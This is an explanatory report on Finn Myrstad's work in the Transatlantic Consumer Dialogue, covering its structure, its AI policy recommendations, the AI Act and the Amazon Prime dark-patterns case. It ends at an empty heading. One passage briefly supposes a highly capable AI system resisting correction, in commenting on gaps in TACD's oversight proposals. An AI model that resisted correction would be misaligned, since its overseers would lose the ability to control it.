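# Finn Myrstad's work in the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue on technology and AI

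## The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue and Myrstad's position in it

Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad is director of digital policy at the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), Norway's publicly funded consumer body. For more than ten years he was also European co-chair of the digital policy committee of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum of EU and US consumer and digital rights groups that agrees on joint recommendations to both governments. The committee covers data, platforms and AI. In 2026 he became European co-chair of the whole network. TACD does not make or enforce rules. Its members use their joint recommendations to try to persuade lawmakers and regulators in Brussels and Washington.

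### Origins and members

TACD began in September 1998, when more than 60 consumer representatives from the EU and the US met in Washington. It traces its origin to two programmes of EU-US economic cooperation, the New Transatlantic Agenda of 1995 and the New Economic Partnership of 1998. Other dialogues grew up around the same programmes. By December 1998, when the two governments issued their *Joint United States-European Union Statement on Chapter IV New Transatlantic Agenda Dialogues* (1998), business and labour dialogues already existed, an environmental one was about to start, and development groups were in contact about another. The governments wrote that they looked forward to recommendations from all the dialogues "on an ongoing basis", but they did not promise to follow any.

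The business dialogue began three years before the consumer dialogue and had a rather different purpose. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002), its member companies wanted to remove inefficiencies caused by excessive regulation, duplication and differences between the US and EU systems. Differences between US and EU rules were therefore already treated as a problem when the consumer groups joined the discussion. TACD has disputed that view in much of its writing on trade since then.

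TACD had 65 member groups in 2002, 20 of them American, according to the White House. *Transatlantic Public Policy Advocacy Through the TACD*, published by AALEP, a Brussels association of public policy advocates, later put the membership at 50 European and 27 US groups. TACD reported 76 members in March 2025 in *Léa Auffret to become Director of the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue Secretariat*. Any European or US consumer organisation that works nationally or internationally may join if it is independent of business and political interests. European members include BEUC (The European Consumer Organisation), the Brussels umbrella group of national consumer bodies. The US members include the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has repeatedly supplied the digital committee's US co-chair.

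The European Commission used to fund TACD, starting in 1999, while Consumers International, the world federation of consumer groups, ran the secretariat. Two philanthropies, the Ford Foundation and Luminate, fund it today. TACD's *Who's who* listed only four staff in late November 2026. The director, Léa Auffret, also headed international affairs at BEUC, and the US coordinator also worked for Public Citizen. A secretariat this small can occasionally commission a study, as it did for a report on trade agreements and the right to repair in November 2025. It cannot test apps or bring lawsuits, so the network depends on its members for evidence.

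### How a joint position comes about

Members elect a Steering Committee, which sets the network's strategy together with the chairs of the policy committees. The Steering Committee that TACD announced in February 2026 has four Europeans and four Americans, so US groups hold half the seats although they make up about a third of the membership. The policy committees also pair European and US leaders. The programme for TACD's *TTIP one year on* (2014) lists a Dutch and a US organisation as leaders of the food committee in June 2014, and a German and a US organisation as leaders of the financial services committee. TACD still names five policy committees: food, intellectual property, digital, trade and financial services. In late 2026, however, it listed co-chairs only for digital and trade, the two fields its funders support.

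A joint position usually starts with something a member already has, such as an investigation of a company's practices or a complaint to a regulator. The relevant committee then drafts a text that groups on both sides of the Atlantic can sign up to. TACD decides by consensus. According to AALEP, organisations from outside the EU and the US could take part as observers and give their views but could not block a consensus decision, which implies that full members could. An adopted text is therefore one that no member objected to strongly enough to block, but not necessarily one that every member would have written. The Steering Committee and the policy chairs also held half-yearly internal meetings, at least in 2015, when TACD reported on one in Brussels. The whole membership meets once a year. At the April 2026 meeting, which TACD described in *Consumer voices united in challenging transatlantic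 times*, members discussed strategy among themselves and then enforcement and product safety with policymakers.

The network then publishes the text under a number. TACD's *Resolution on Data Flows in the TransAtlantic Trade and Investment Partnership* (2013) is numbered INFOSOC 50/13 because the digital policy committee was then called the Information Society (Infosoc) committee. The resolution urged negotiators to leave data flows out of the trade agreement.

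Members then take the resolutions to the officials they know. In remarks to US trade officials, which the Consumer Federation of America published under *Consumer Protection*, a speaker for the group mentioned bringing copies of recent TACD resolutions. The network also writes directly to lawmakers. The World Privacy Forum, another US member, describes in *Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD)* a letter in which the network told a congressional subcommittee that European privacy controls were important and not burdensome. Ed Mierzwinski, then US co-chair of the Steering Committee, wrote in U.S. PIRG's *EU-US Consumers Hold Meeting on Trade Threats* that members met trade negotiators regularly and that the US government was accessible, even though its positions disappointed him. At the June 2014 event, the chief negotiators of both sides shared a stage with their critics.

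This kind of access is worth having, but the recommendations are not binding. In *The Transatlantic Consumers Dialogue recommendations for WG10*, a submission to an EU-US working group, TACD called itself a "formal mechanism" for consumer input. That fairly describes the invitation the governments issued in 1998, but it gives TACD no vote or veto, and officials can ignore resolutions they dislike.

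### The institutions and laws it tries to influence

The main US addressee is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Under then-chair Lina Khan, the FTC set up an informal dialogue with the European Commission on consumer protection. Staff could invite consumer groups to some discussions and keep other discussions private, especially those on enforcement.

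Two forums for talks between the governments also matter. The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) was a proposed EU-US free trade agreement. Negotiations began in 2013, stalled in 2016 and never produced a treaty. The dispute was more about regulation than tariffs. Negotiators expected many of the gains to come from reducing trade barriers caused by differing regulations and standards, and consumer groups feared that protective laws would count as barriers. The Trade and Technology Council (TTC), set up in 2021, was a looser forum where EU and US officials discussed technology and trade policy. Its working groups covered platforms, data governance, AI and other subjects that TACD (2021) considered relevant to consumers.

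Most of the terms used here come from four EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, governs how organisations may collect and use personal data and gives people rights over data about them. The Digital Services Act sets duties for online platforms, including on illegal content, advertising and interface design. The Digital Markets Act sets rules for a handful of very large "gatekeeper" platforms to keep markets open to rivals. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to the risk they pose. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act.

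TACD says its *Digital policy committee* works on "harmonisation and protection" in digital rights and on ensuring that industry puts laws such as the GDPR into practice. It does not define harmonisation there, and the word could mean equally strong protection on both sides of the Atlantic, shared definitions, or each side accepting the other's rules as good enough. A company and a consumer group would choose different meanings.

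### Myrstad's posts and their dates

In 2012 the committee's European co-chair was Thomas Nortvedt, Myrstad's colleague at the Norwegian Consumer Council, who served with Lillie Coney of EPIC (EPIC, 2012). By 24 June 2014 the European co-chair was Kostas Rossoglou of BEUC, and his US counterpart was Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy. Myrstad spoke as European co-chair at a European Parliament hearing on trade agreements and data protection on 16 June 2015 (TACD, *Trade agreements and data flows*). He must therefore have taken over between June 2014 and June 2015, during the TTIP negotiations.

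Later sources consistently list Myrstad as European co-chair. They include *Finn Myrstad*, his speaker biography for the 2018 international conference of data protection commissioners, a 2023 letter to President Biden on AI, and TACD's *Activity Report 2023-2024*, which lists Calli Schroeder, EPIC's global privacy counsel, as his US counterpart.

It is less certain whether Myrstad still co-chairs the digital committee in late 2026, because TACD's list of officers is inconsistent. In March 2026 TACD still named Myrstad and Schroeder as co-chairs. By late November its list gave those posts to Linn Høgåsen, a senior digital policy officer at the Norwegian Consumer Council, and Maria Villegas Bravo, a lawyer at EPIC, but it also called Myrstad and Schroeder "interim" co-chairs of the same committee. EPIC's staff pages suggest that the posts have changed hands. *Maria Villegas Bravo* describes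 her as US chair of the digital group, while *Calli Schroeder* mentions only a seat on the Steering Committee. Most likely Myrstad and Schroeder handed over to colleagues between March and November, and the interim labels are left over from the transition. Either way, the Norwegian Consumer Council and EPIC still hold the two posts.

When TACD announced the Steering Committee election on 10 February 2026, it named Myrstad and Susan Weinstock, chief executive of the Consumer Federation of America, as the committee's incoming co-chairs. He appears in the November list as the network's European co-chair, a position that Isabelle Buscke of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations held in 2025.

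In these posts, he draws on his main job at the Norwegian Consumer Council. He has worked there since April 2013, according to his professional profile, *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*, and leads a team that researches, campaigns and litigates. The 2018 conference biography credits him with successful complaints against Apple's iCloud, Tinder and the running app Runkeeper over issues such as privacy violations and unfair contract terms. Later projects covered internet-connected devices, tracking by advertisers, and dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. Such complaints document a company's practices in detail, and if the company runs the same product in the United States, an American group can submit the findings to a US regulator. The network's case against Amazon's subscription practices took roughly that route.

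Some descriptions overstate the role. *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*, another speaker biography, published by the OECD, says he "develops and promotes international standards" as European chair of the digital committee. The committee writes recommendations, and other people decide whether any of them becomes a standard.

In 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gave Myrstad one of its Rise25 awards, which go to 25 people for work towards a more ethical, responsible and inclusive internet. Charlotte Slaiman, vice president of the US group Public Knowledge, also received one. TACD reported the awards as an honour for two of its own, though Mozilla gave them to Myrstad and Slaiman as individuals.

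### Who speaks in a TACD document

The reference number on a policy paper starts with a code for the committee it came from, followed by a number and a year. DIGI stands for the digital policy committee and TRAD for the trade committee, while older digital papers carry INFOSOC. The reference number doesn't show who drafted the paper, and there may be no single drafter, since the text has been through a committee and a consensus decision.

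When Myrstad told the European Parliament in June 2015 that personal data transfers did not belong in TTIP, he was presenting a position that TACD had published in INFOSOC 50/13 in October 2013, before he became co-chair. He may have fully agreed with the position, but on this evidence he did not originate it. Positions in papers that the committee issued during his tenure may not have originated with him either.

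People usually sign TACD letters in an official capacity. In *TACD letter to Malmström*, Goyens and Mierzwinski (2014) asked Cecilia Malmström, the incoming EU trade commissioner, for a meeting with US consumer groups. Monique Goyens then ran BEUC and Mierzwinski worked for U.S. PIRG, a federation of public interest groups, but both signed as co-chairs of TACD. Such a signature shows that the signatory endorsed the letter and took responsibility for it, but not who wrote it. This matters more since Myrstad's promotion to co-chair of the whole network, because he may now have to sign letters on subjects far from his work in Oslo, such as medicine prices or unsafe toys.

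Myrstad's writing under his own name is better evidence of his views than statements issued in TACD's name. Those statements, such as the November 2025 warning about the Digital Omnibus, give the network's public position but do not show any one member's part in it. In August 2025, TACD published a blog post by Myrstad on Snapchat's use of teenagers' data for AI, in which he complained that regulators were failing to enforce the rules on technology companies.

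## What the network asks for on data, platforms and AI

### Advertising, marketplaces and digital fairness

In 2011 TACD asked the EU and the US to reform behavioural advertising, in which companies track what people do online to choose ads for them. On 15 June 2021 its digital policy committee issued the *Resolution on Regulating Digital Services* (2021), about the European Commission's draft of the Digital Services Act. TACD wanted the law to stop platforms from combining personal data across websites and to allow profiling only of people who had genuinely opted in. It also wanted lawmakers to consider phasing out ads based on pervasive tracking. The same month, the Norwegian Consumer Council went further and called for a ban in its report *Time to ban surveillance-based advertising* (2021). On 1 June 2022 TACD (2022) called reform insufficient and asked for a full ban.

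Much of TACD's case for the ban rests on US law. Under the statute the FTC enforces, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. TACD argued that the practice met each part of this test. To show that people do not want tracking, it cited a 2021 report that 96% of US iPhone users refused it once Apple required apps to ask permission. That is good evidence about preferences, but it also suggests that giving users a simple choice can work, which was closer to TACD's position in 2021.

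The EU did not adopt a full ban. Wolters and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) explain in *The EU Digital Services Act* that the law requires transparency about ads and makes very large platforms keep public archives of them. It bans ads based on profiling only if they use sensitive data or target minors.

Someone who buys a defective smoke alarm through an online marketplace may never find out who sold it. In 2021, TACD's main demand on marketplaces was that the platform be liable for damages if it ignored credible evidence of illegal sales, failed to identify the supplier, misled the buyer or had a predominant influence over the seller. The platform could then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

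In December 2021 TACD, through its trade committee, also asked EU and US authorities to share data on dangerous products sold online, investigate together and organise joint recalls (TACD, 2021). It cited a test in which European consumer groups bought 250 products from online marketplaces and found that 66% failed EU safety laws. The test showed that dangerous goods were easy to buy, but 66% is not the failure rate for everything on sale there, because the groups had picked products that looked risky. In the same paper TACD asked the authorities to exchange ideas on restricting surveillance-based advertising, including ways to prohibit it.

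On 27 February 2026, TACD and about 30 other groups signed the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Letter to EU Institutions* (2026). They complained that technology companies lock customers in and then let their services get worse. They asked the EU to make switching practical, reduce dependence on the largest companies, enforce existing law and adopt a strong new law, the Digital Fairness Act. On 13 March, TACD signed BEUC's *Joint call for an ambitious Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to TACD's summary, the demands in that letter include bans on the most harmful dark patterns and addictive features, a duty to design services fairly from the outset, and special protection for minors.

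The Commission published its proposal on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, found many valuable ideas in the proposal but questioned its scope and coherence. All four authors had wanted the law and signed the March letter.

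Industry disputes that the EU needs the Digital Fairness Act. DigitalEurope's *DFA Industry Joint Letter* (2026) argued that the Commission relied on a 2024 review of consumer law completed before the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act fully applied. The consumer groups replied that those laws cover too little. They are right that enforcement cannot extend a law to practices it doesn't cover, but a 2024 review could not show how much those laws would leave uncovered.

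### The AI priorities of May 2023

The digital policy committee's fullest position on AI is *Policy priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, which TACD (2023) issued on 23 May 2023 as DIGI 01/23. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and ChatGPT had been public for six months. TACD made ten recommendations to lawmakers in Europe and the United States:

1. Mandatory rules on fairness, accountability and transparency should apply to everyone responsible for an AI system.
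2. The legal definition of AI should protect consumers without covering virtually all software.
3. Lawmakers should ban certain uses or suspend them indefinitely.
4. High-risk systems should undergo an independent audit before they go on the market or into continued use.
5. Civil society groups should help design technical standards.
6. People should be able to object to a decision that significantly affects them and ask a human to review it.
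7. Humans should be able to understand and override high-risk systems.
8. Developers should build in privacy from the start, which rules out training on indiscriminately scraped data.
9. Developers should also build in security, including protection against people who corrupt training data.
10. Consumers should have a right to complain and to seek redress together.

TACD's third recommendation would ban emotion recognition, facial analysis in public places, social scoring, predictive policing and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by physical features). It would also ban AI that harms people by distorting their behaviour without their awareness or by exploiting their vulnerabilities.

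TACD's evidence for these bans is uneven. On facial analysis, it cited a December 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST tested algorithms from most of the industry and found that false matches were up to 100 times more likely for non-white people than for white people. That figure describes the largest gaps in seven-year-old software, so it is a poor guide to systems on sale in 2026. TACD also objected that people in a crowd rarely get a chance to consent. This is the stronger ground for a permanent ban, because better software could reduce the errors but would not solve the consent problem.

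TACD cited a 2019 review on emotion recognition by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who found no reliable evidence that facial movements reveal a person's emotional state. This is a serious problem for software that infers anger from a scowl. But the finding does not cover other signals such as voice, and one of TACD's own examples was a Spotify patent for inferring emotion from voices. A patent shows that a company has considered a technology, but doesn't show that the company sells it. TACD cited no study on predictive policing.

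In the paper's best-documented case of harm, the Dutch government, using an automated system, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. Some went bankrupt or had to move house. None of the seven bans clearly covers such a system, so the audit, the right to human review and the right to redress would matter more.

### A loan application under these rules

If a lender used an AI system to decide who gets a loan, a refused applicant would have a right to human review under TACD's proposals, because TACD named credit scoring as an example of a system that can significantly affect people. TACD did not define "high-risk", but the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and TACD presumably would too.

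Before launch, an independent auditor would examine the system and publish an impact assessment. TACD's annex lists what the assessment must cover, including the decisions the system makes, its inputs and logic, its effects on fundamental rights, and yearly checks for accuracy and bias. If the system refused applicants from immigrant neighbourhoods more often than others with the same repayment record, the audit should reveal this. The auditor would also examine the data the system uses. Payment history is an ordinary input, but a lender that judged trustworthiness from social media posts or guesses about health would be close to the social scoring that TACD wants to ban.

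If the system refused a customer, the lender would have to tell her that it had used AI and explain how the system reached its decision. She could object and ask for an employee to review the decision. That employee would need to understand the result and have the power to reverse it. As good practice, the lender would also document the outcomes of human oversight, which would show whether reviews ever change decisions.

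If the review did not help, she could complain to a public authority. TACD wants the country where the breach took place to handle enforcement, even if the AI company has its headquarters elsewhere. The authority could fine the lender, and other refused customers could join her in seeking compensation. If the developer had built the model on unlawfully collected data, regulators could also consider ordering it to delete the model, because deleting only the data would let the company keep what the model had learned from it. TACD cites the FTC's case against Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, as a precedent. Kurbo had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected without parents' permission.

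TACD did not specify how much bias would make a system fail its audit, or who would choose and pay the auditor. It also did not define AI, so a lender using a simple points-based scorecard could not tell whether the rules applied.

### The letter to President Biden

Four weeks later, on 20 June 2023, Myrstad and Schroeder signed a letter to President Joe Biden as co-chairs of the digital policy committee. In the letter, TACD (2023) asked for action on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. TACD wanted regulators to enforce existing laws immediately, governments to be cautious about using the technology in the public sector, and lawmakers to pass new rules where existing law left gaps. It also wanted a complete ban on clearly harmful uses. MediaPost's *Watchdog Seeks Ban On 'Harmful' Uses Of AI* took its title from this request, although the letter gave no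 example of such a use. TACD also asked that the TTC not undermine binding standards.

People could already observe most of the harms described in the letter. TACD warned that companies were absorbing personal data that might be impossible to remove from trained models, and that biased training data would lead to more discriminatory content. It also named manipulation, false information, market concentration, and heavy use of water and electricity. For details, it referred to reports by its members Public Citizen, EPIC and the Norwegian Consumer Council. The Norwegian report, *Ghost in the machine*, came out the same day and called for strict guidelines on generative AI in the public sector, so it may be one source of the letter's request for caution there.

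The harms do not include loss of human control over advanced AI. The May priorities call for human oversight, meaning that a person can overrule a particular decision, such as a refused loan. That oversight would be of little use against a highly capable system that resisted correction.

TACD's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights*, which announced the Norwegian report, quotes Myrstad. He said that technology was not "some uncontrollable force" and that rights, regulation and society's values had to shape it. "We are in the driver seat if we choose to be," he added. He was talking about society's power over companies and their products, not whether future systems could escape their operators' control.

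He put more weight on enforcement than the letter did. He said existing laws could tackle many of the problems, and that big technology companies could not be trusted to fix them on their own. He expected the AI Act to have a significant effect, but because people were already using generative AI, he wanted "robust enforcement in the meantime" from national authorities.

### How the law compares in December 2026

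The AI Act now bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The bans touch on all seven uses in TACD's list, but most are narrower.

| Use TACD would ban | What the AI Act does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partial |
| Facial analysis in public places | Bans real-time identification for law enforcement, with exceptions | Partial |
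| Harmful manipulation | Bans it if significant harm results or is likely | Close |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | Bans it if it exploits age, disability or social or economic situation and the harm is significant | Close |
| Social scoring | Bans it for public and private bodies if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Close |
| Biometric categorisation | Bans it for deducing certain protected characteristics | Partial |
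| Predictive policing | Bans predictions about a person based only on profiling or personality traits | Partial |

A shop may still be able to use software that guesses customers' moods, since the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education. Police may still predict which streets will see more crime, because the ban on crime prediction generally excludes predictions about places, according to Freshfields. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the bans can still be unlawful under the GDPR.

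The closest matches are weak evidence of TACD's influence. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission's original proposal already contained bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups and some social scoring. That proposal dates from 2021, two years before TACD published its list.

Two of the Act's bans cover practices that are not on that list. One prohibits untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, which TACD had criticised as a privacy issue. The other prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The letter to Biden had asked, in general terms, for this kind of complete ban on harmful uses.

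TACD got much less on audits. Under the European Commission's *Article 43* text, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, check their own compliance without any outside body. That text predates the amendments of July 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* mentions no new audit requirement among them. The amendments postponed the high-risk duties for credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In 2023, Myrstad wanted authorities to cover the interim period, which will now have lasted four and a half years. Until the duties apply, a refused borrower in the EU relies mainly on older law, such as the GDPR's right to human intervention in significant, fully automated decisions.

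The United States has no comparable federal list of banned uses, and Congress has passed no general AI law. Older laws cover some uses of AI. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive AI products, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused borrower to the specific reasons, though not to a review by a human. State law varies widely. Illinois, for example, has required companies since 2008 to get consent before collecting face scans or fingerprints, and it lets people sue, which is close to what TACD wants for biometric data. Much of the federal protection depends on the FTC, and TACD has since warned that recent developments threaten the agency's independence.

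### The case against broad bans and compulsory audits

Some critics think even the existing EU rules go too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments postponed the problem without fixing it. Meta (2026) told the Commission that EU rules had delayed products and kept some services out of Europe entirely. Meta has an interest in lighter rules, but consumers do lose out when useful products never reach them.

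A more serious, practical objection to audits is that an auditor needs a standard to measure a system against. Cooley reports that the EU postponed its high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late. If every credit-scoring system had needed an outside audit by August 2026, lenders could have faced long waits and auditors who disagreed about what counted as a pass. Small lenders would probably have suffered most.

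TACD and the other signatories of the February 2026 letter answered the general complaint about regulation by saying that it guides innovation and creates a level playing field. They gave no figures on the cost of compliance, so this does not answer the practical objection. A better reply is that a company checking its own system has an incentive to pass it, while the wrongly refused borrower bears the consequences of a mistake. Late standards justify delaying outside audits, but not making self-assessment permanent. The AI Act already lets the Commission extend outside assessment to credit scoring after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

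The critics have a stronger case against a total ban on emotion recognition. TACD's proposal has no exception for medical uses, which the AI Act permits even at work and in schools. The 2019 review is a good reason to make manufacturers prove that a medical emotion recognition device works, but it does not show that such a device is impossible.

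## How European consumer research reaches US regulators and lawmakers

In its resolutions, TACD tells American officials what it thinks the law should be. An investigation by one of its members can also give them evidence that a particular company may be breaking existing law. The best-documented example concerns Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes free delivery and video.

### Cancelling Prime, screen by screen

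In October and November 2020, staff at the Norwegian Consumer Council tried to cancel Amazon Prime on an iPhone and captured each screen. They repeated the test on other devices, in the EU and the US, and found only minor variations. The council published the results on 14 January 2021 in *You Can Log Out, but You Can Never Leave*, which names Myrstad as the contact but lists no authors.

Joining took two clicks. To leave, a customer had to open the menu, choose "Account", scroll down to "Prime membership", find a small "Manage membership" link above a large display of benefits, and press "End Membership". That did not end the membership. Three more pages followed:

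1. The first warned the customer about benefits she would lose. To go on, she had to pick "Cancel My Benefits" from a group of buttons that also let her stay or postpone the decision.
2. The second offered her a saving of $36.88 a year if she switched to annual payments. The button she needed now read "Continue to Cancel".
3. The third offered a pause. Only below that, and below another warning, could she end the membership, either at once with a refund or at the end of the billing period.

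If she clicked one of the warnings along the way, she left the process and had to start again. After she cancelled, Amazon emailed her a "Continue Prime" button that restored the subscription in one click.

The council counted at least seven clicks to cancel Amazon Prime. It concluded that the process broke EU law on unfair commercial practices and might also break US law. Its evidence about the design is strong, since anyone with a Prime account could have repeated the test. The council also found that cancelling Prime Video alone was much easier, so Amazon evidently knew how to build a simpler process. The evidence about the effect on customers is weaker, because the council did not measure how many people gave up trying to cancel Prime. About a quarter of 1,000 Norwegians surveyed reported trouble cancelling a digital subscription, but that figure covers all such services.

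According to Myrstad, the design of Amazon Prime's cancellation process relied on members' fear of loss. "They play on your fears," he said in a New York Times story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Consumer groups target Amazon Prime's cancellation process*. Amazon told Fortune (2021) that it strongly disagreed that the process created uncertainty, and said the screens gave members a full view of what they were cancelling.

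### The complaints of January 2021

Seventeen consumer groups took action on the day the report appeared, according to TACD. The Norwegian council filed a legal complaint in Norway. Groups in the Netherlands, Denmark, Greece, France and Switzerland took the findings to their own authorities, and seven US members of TACD wrote to the FTC. In that letter, quoted in Public Citizen's *FTC Complaint*, they called Prime a "roach motel" that was easy to enter and hard to escape. The Consumer Federation of America (2021), which signed the letter, said the groups had also urged the FTC to work with Congress on a law against dark patterns.

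Five days later, Myrstad and Burcu Kilic of Public Citizen, then co-chairs of the digital policy committee, signed TACD's *You Can Log Out, but You can Never Leave* (2021), a one-page letter supporting the members' request. Myrstad and Kilic asked authorities in the EU and the US to set a precedent by issuing a decision against Amazon. The letter contained little new evidence, but it showed the FTC that groups on both sides of the Atlantic supported the US complaint. TACD and BEUC also wrote jointly to the European Commission and the European Parliament.

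In February, EPIC (2021) filed a separate complaint about Prime with the attorney general of the District of Columbia.

### The lawsuit and the settlement

The FTC had been investigating Prime since March 2021, according to Gordon's *Jeff Bezos and Andy Jassy are getting hauled to testify about Amazon* (2022). Unlike a consumer group, the FTC could compel Amazon to hand over documents and its executives to testify. In September 2022 it rejected Amazon's request to cancel subpoenas to founder Jeff Bezos and chief executive Andy Jassy. By then the FTC was also looking at other Amazon subscriptions, including Audible and Kindle Unlimited.

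The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had signed up millions of people for Prime without their consent, often at checkout, and had deliberately made it hard to leave. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected easier designs because those designs hurt profits. Amazon reportedly called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic poem. The FTC relied on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which requires companies to disclose the terms of recurring subscriptions and offer a simple way to cancel.

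The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group for online advertising, supported Amazon's attempt to have the case dismissed. It argued that the FTC wanted to "regulate and punish truthful statements made in advertising", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Settles 'Dark Patterns' Charges For $2.5 Billion*. It said the agency was using "dark patterns" as a sinister name for ordinary marketing and design choices, such as colour. The argument is partly valid as a criticism of the Norwegian report, which treats even a warning about lost benefits as manipulation. People who cancel Prime do lose free delivery, and some will want to know that first. But one warning would have been enough, and the 2010 law requires a simple way to cancel whether or not the messages shown during the process are true.

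About a week before the settlement, Judge John Chun in Seattle ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms. The ruling also left two executives personally liable for any violations the FTC went on to prove, according to Courthouse News' *Judge deals Amazon costly defeat ahead of FTC trial* (2025). Chun left the jury to decide whether cancelling was simple, because customers who clicked "End Membership" had to confirm their choice three more times (Goodwin, 2025). The three pages in the Norwegian screenshots match that description.

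Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion on 25 September 2025, days into the trial and before the jury reached a verdict. The settlement comprised a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. Amazon also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and let people cancel by the same method they had used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay.

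Amazon did not admit wrongdoing. It said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" and that it had already made the changes the settlement required, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025). The claim about the changes is at least partly plausible. MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules* notes that Amazon had revised its cancellation process shortly before the lawsuit, although the FTC said problems remained. The investigation may therefore have produced some of the practical benefit to customers two years before the settlement.

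EPIC welcomed the outcome but found it too weak. In *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Manipulative Subscription Practices Identified Years Ago* (2025), it complained that the settlement did not clearly define a "simple mechanism" for cancelling. It also put the payment at about 1% of Amazon's market value. Amazon was worth more than $2 trillion, so the correct figure was closer to 0.1%, which would have strengthened EPIC's criticism.

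### How much credit the network deserves

In TACD's statement *Amazon's $2.5 Billion FTC Settlement*, Myrstad called the settlement "a direct result of dedicated advocacy and collaborative civil society action". TACD also claims in the statement that the 2021 complaints first brought Amazon's dark patterns to regulators' attention. EPIC wrote that the FTC's case was "based on" practices that EPIC, the Norwegian council and TACD had highlighted.

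The FTC mentioned no consumer group when it announced the lawsuit or the settlement. This is only weak evidence that consumer groups had no influence, because agencies have little incentive to share credit. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair in 2025, credited the "Trump-Vance FTC" with winning a case that his predecessor Lina Khan had brought.

Gordon dates the start of the investigation to March 2021, about two months after the complaints, which fits the network's account. However, Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* places the start in President Trump's first term, which ended on 20 January 2021. That would mean the FTC opened the investigation within six days of the complaints or was already working on it. Gordon's date is more specific and probably correct. Even so, the FTC already knew about dark patterns before the complaints. In the agenda for a 2021 workshop,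 the FTC (2021) said it had confronted them for years and cited two cases from 2020.

A bigger problem for the claim is that the lawsuit covered more than cancellation, the subject of the Norwegian report. The council described how easy it was to join Prime, but did not investigate whether people were joining by accident. It also did not examine when Amazon disclosed its terms, which was the violation the judge found before trial. Some of the most damaging evidence came from inside Amazon, where staff had described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer", and the council could not have found it by testing the service on an iPhone.

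The complaints probably helped start the investigation or steer it towards cancellation. "Direct result" is too strong, because the FTC spent more than four years building a broader case with its own evidence. Myrstad was more accurate in a statement from the Norwegian Consumer Council (2025), where he called the outcome proof that transatlantic cooperation works and also said the FTC had "done an impressive job".

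### The doll that regulators treated differently

An earlier Norwegian test reached Washington in a similar way, but with less success. In December 2016 the Norwegian Consumer Council published an analysis of internet-connected toys, including My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions through a phone app. Anyone nearby with a phone could connect to the doll over Bluetooth without a password, then listen and talk to the child through it. The app sent children's speech to a US company, and the doll had scripted lines praising Disney products. Myrstad used Cayla as an example in a 2018 TED talk.

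The Norwegian council complained to authorities in Norway. In the United States, EPIC and three other groups complained to the FTC, arguing among other things that the toys broke the law on children's online privacy. Germany's telecommunications regulator acted fastest, banning Cayla in February 2017 as a concealed listening device and telling parents to destroy it. France's data protection authority formally ordered the manufacturer to fix the problems in December 2017. The FTC updated its guidance that year to clarify that children's privacy law covers connected toys, but it announced no case against Cayla's manufacturer.

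The evidence was much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, so the difference lay in what each regulator could do and chose to do with it. Germany had a law against disguised surveillance equipment that covered the doll almost perfectly. In the Prime case, it was the FTC that had a well-suited law, and its commissioners were willing to pursue a lawsuit for years.

### Direct contact with the FTC and Congress

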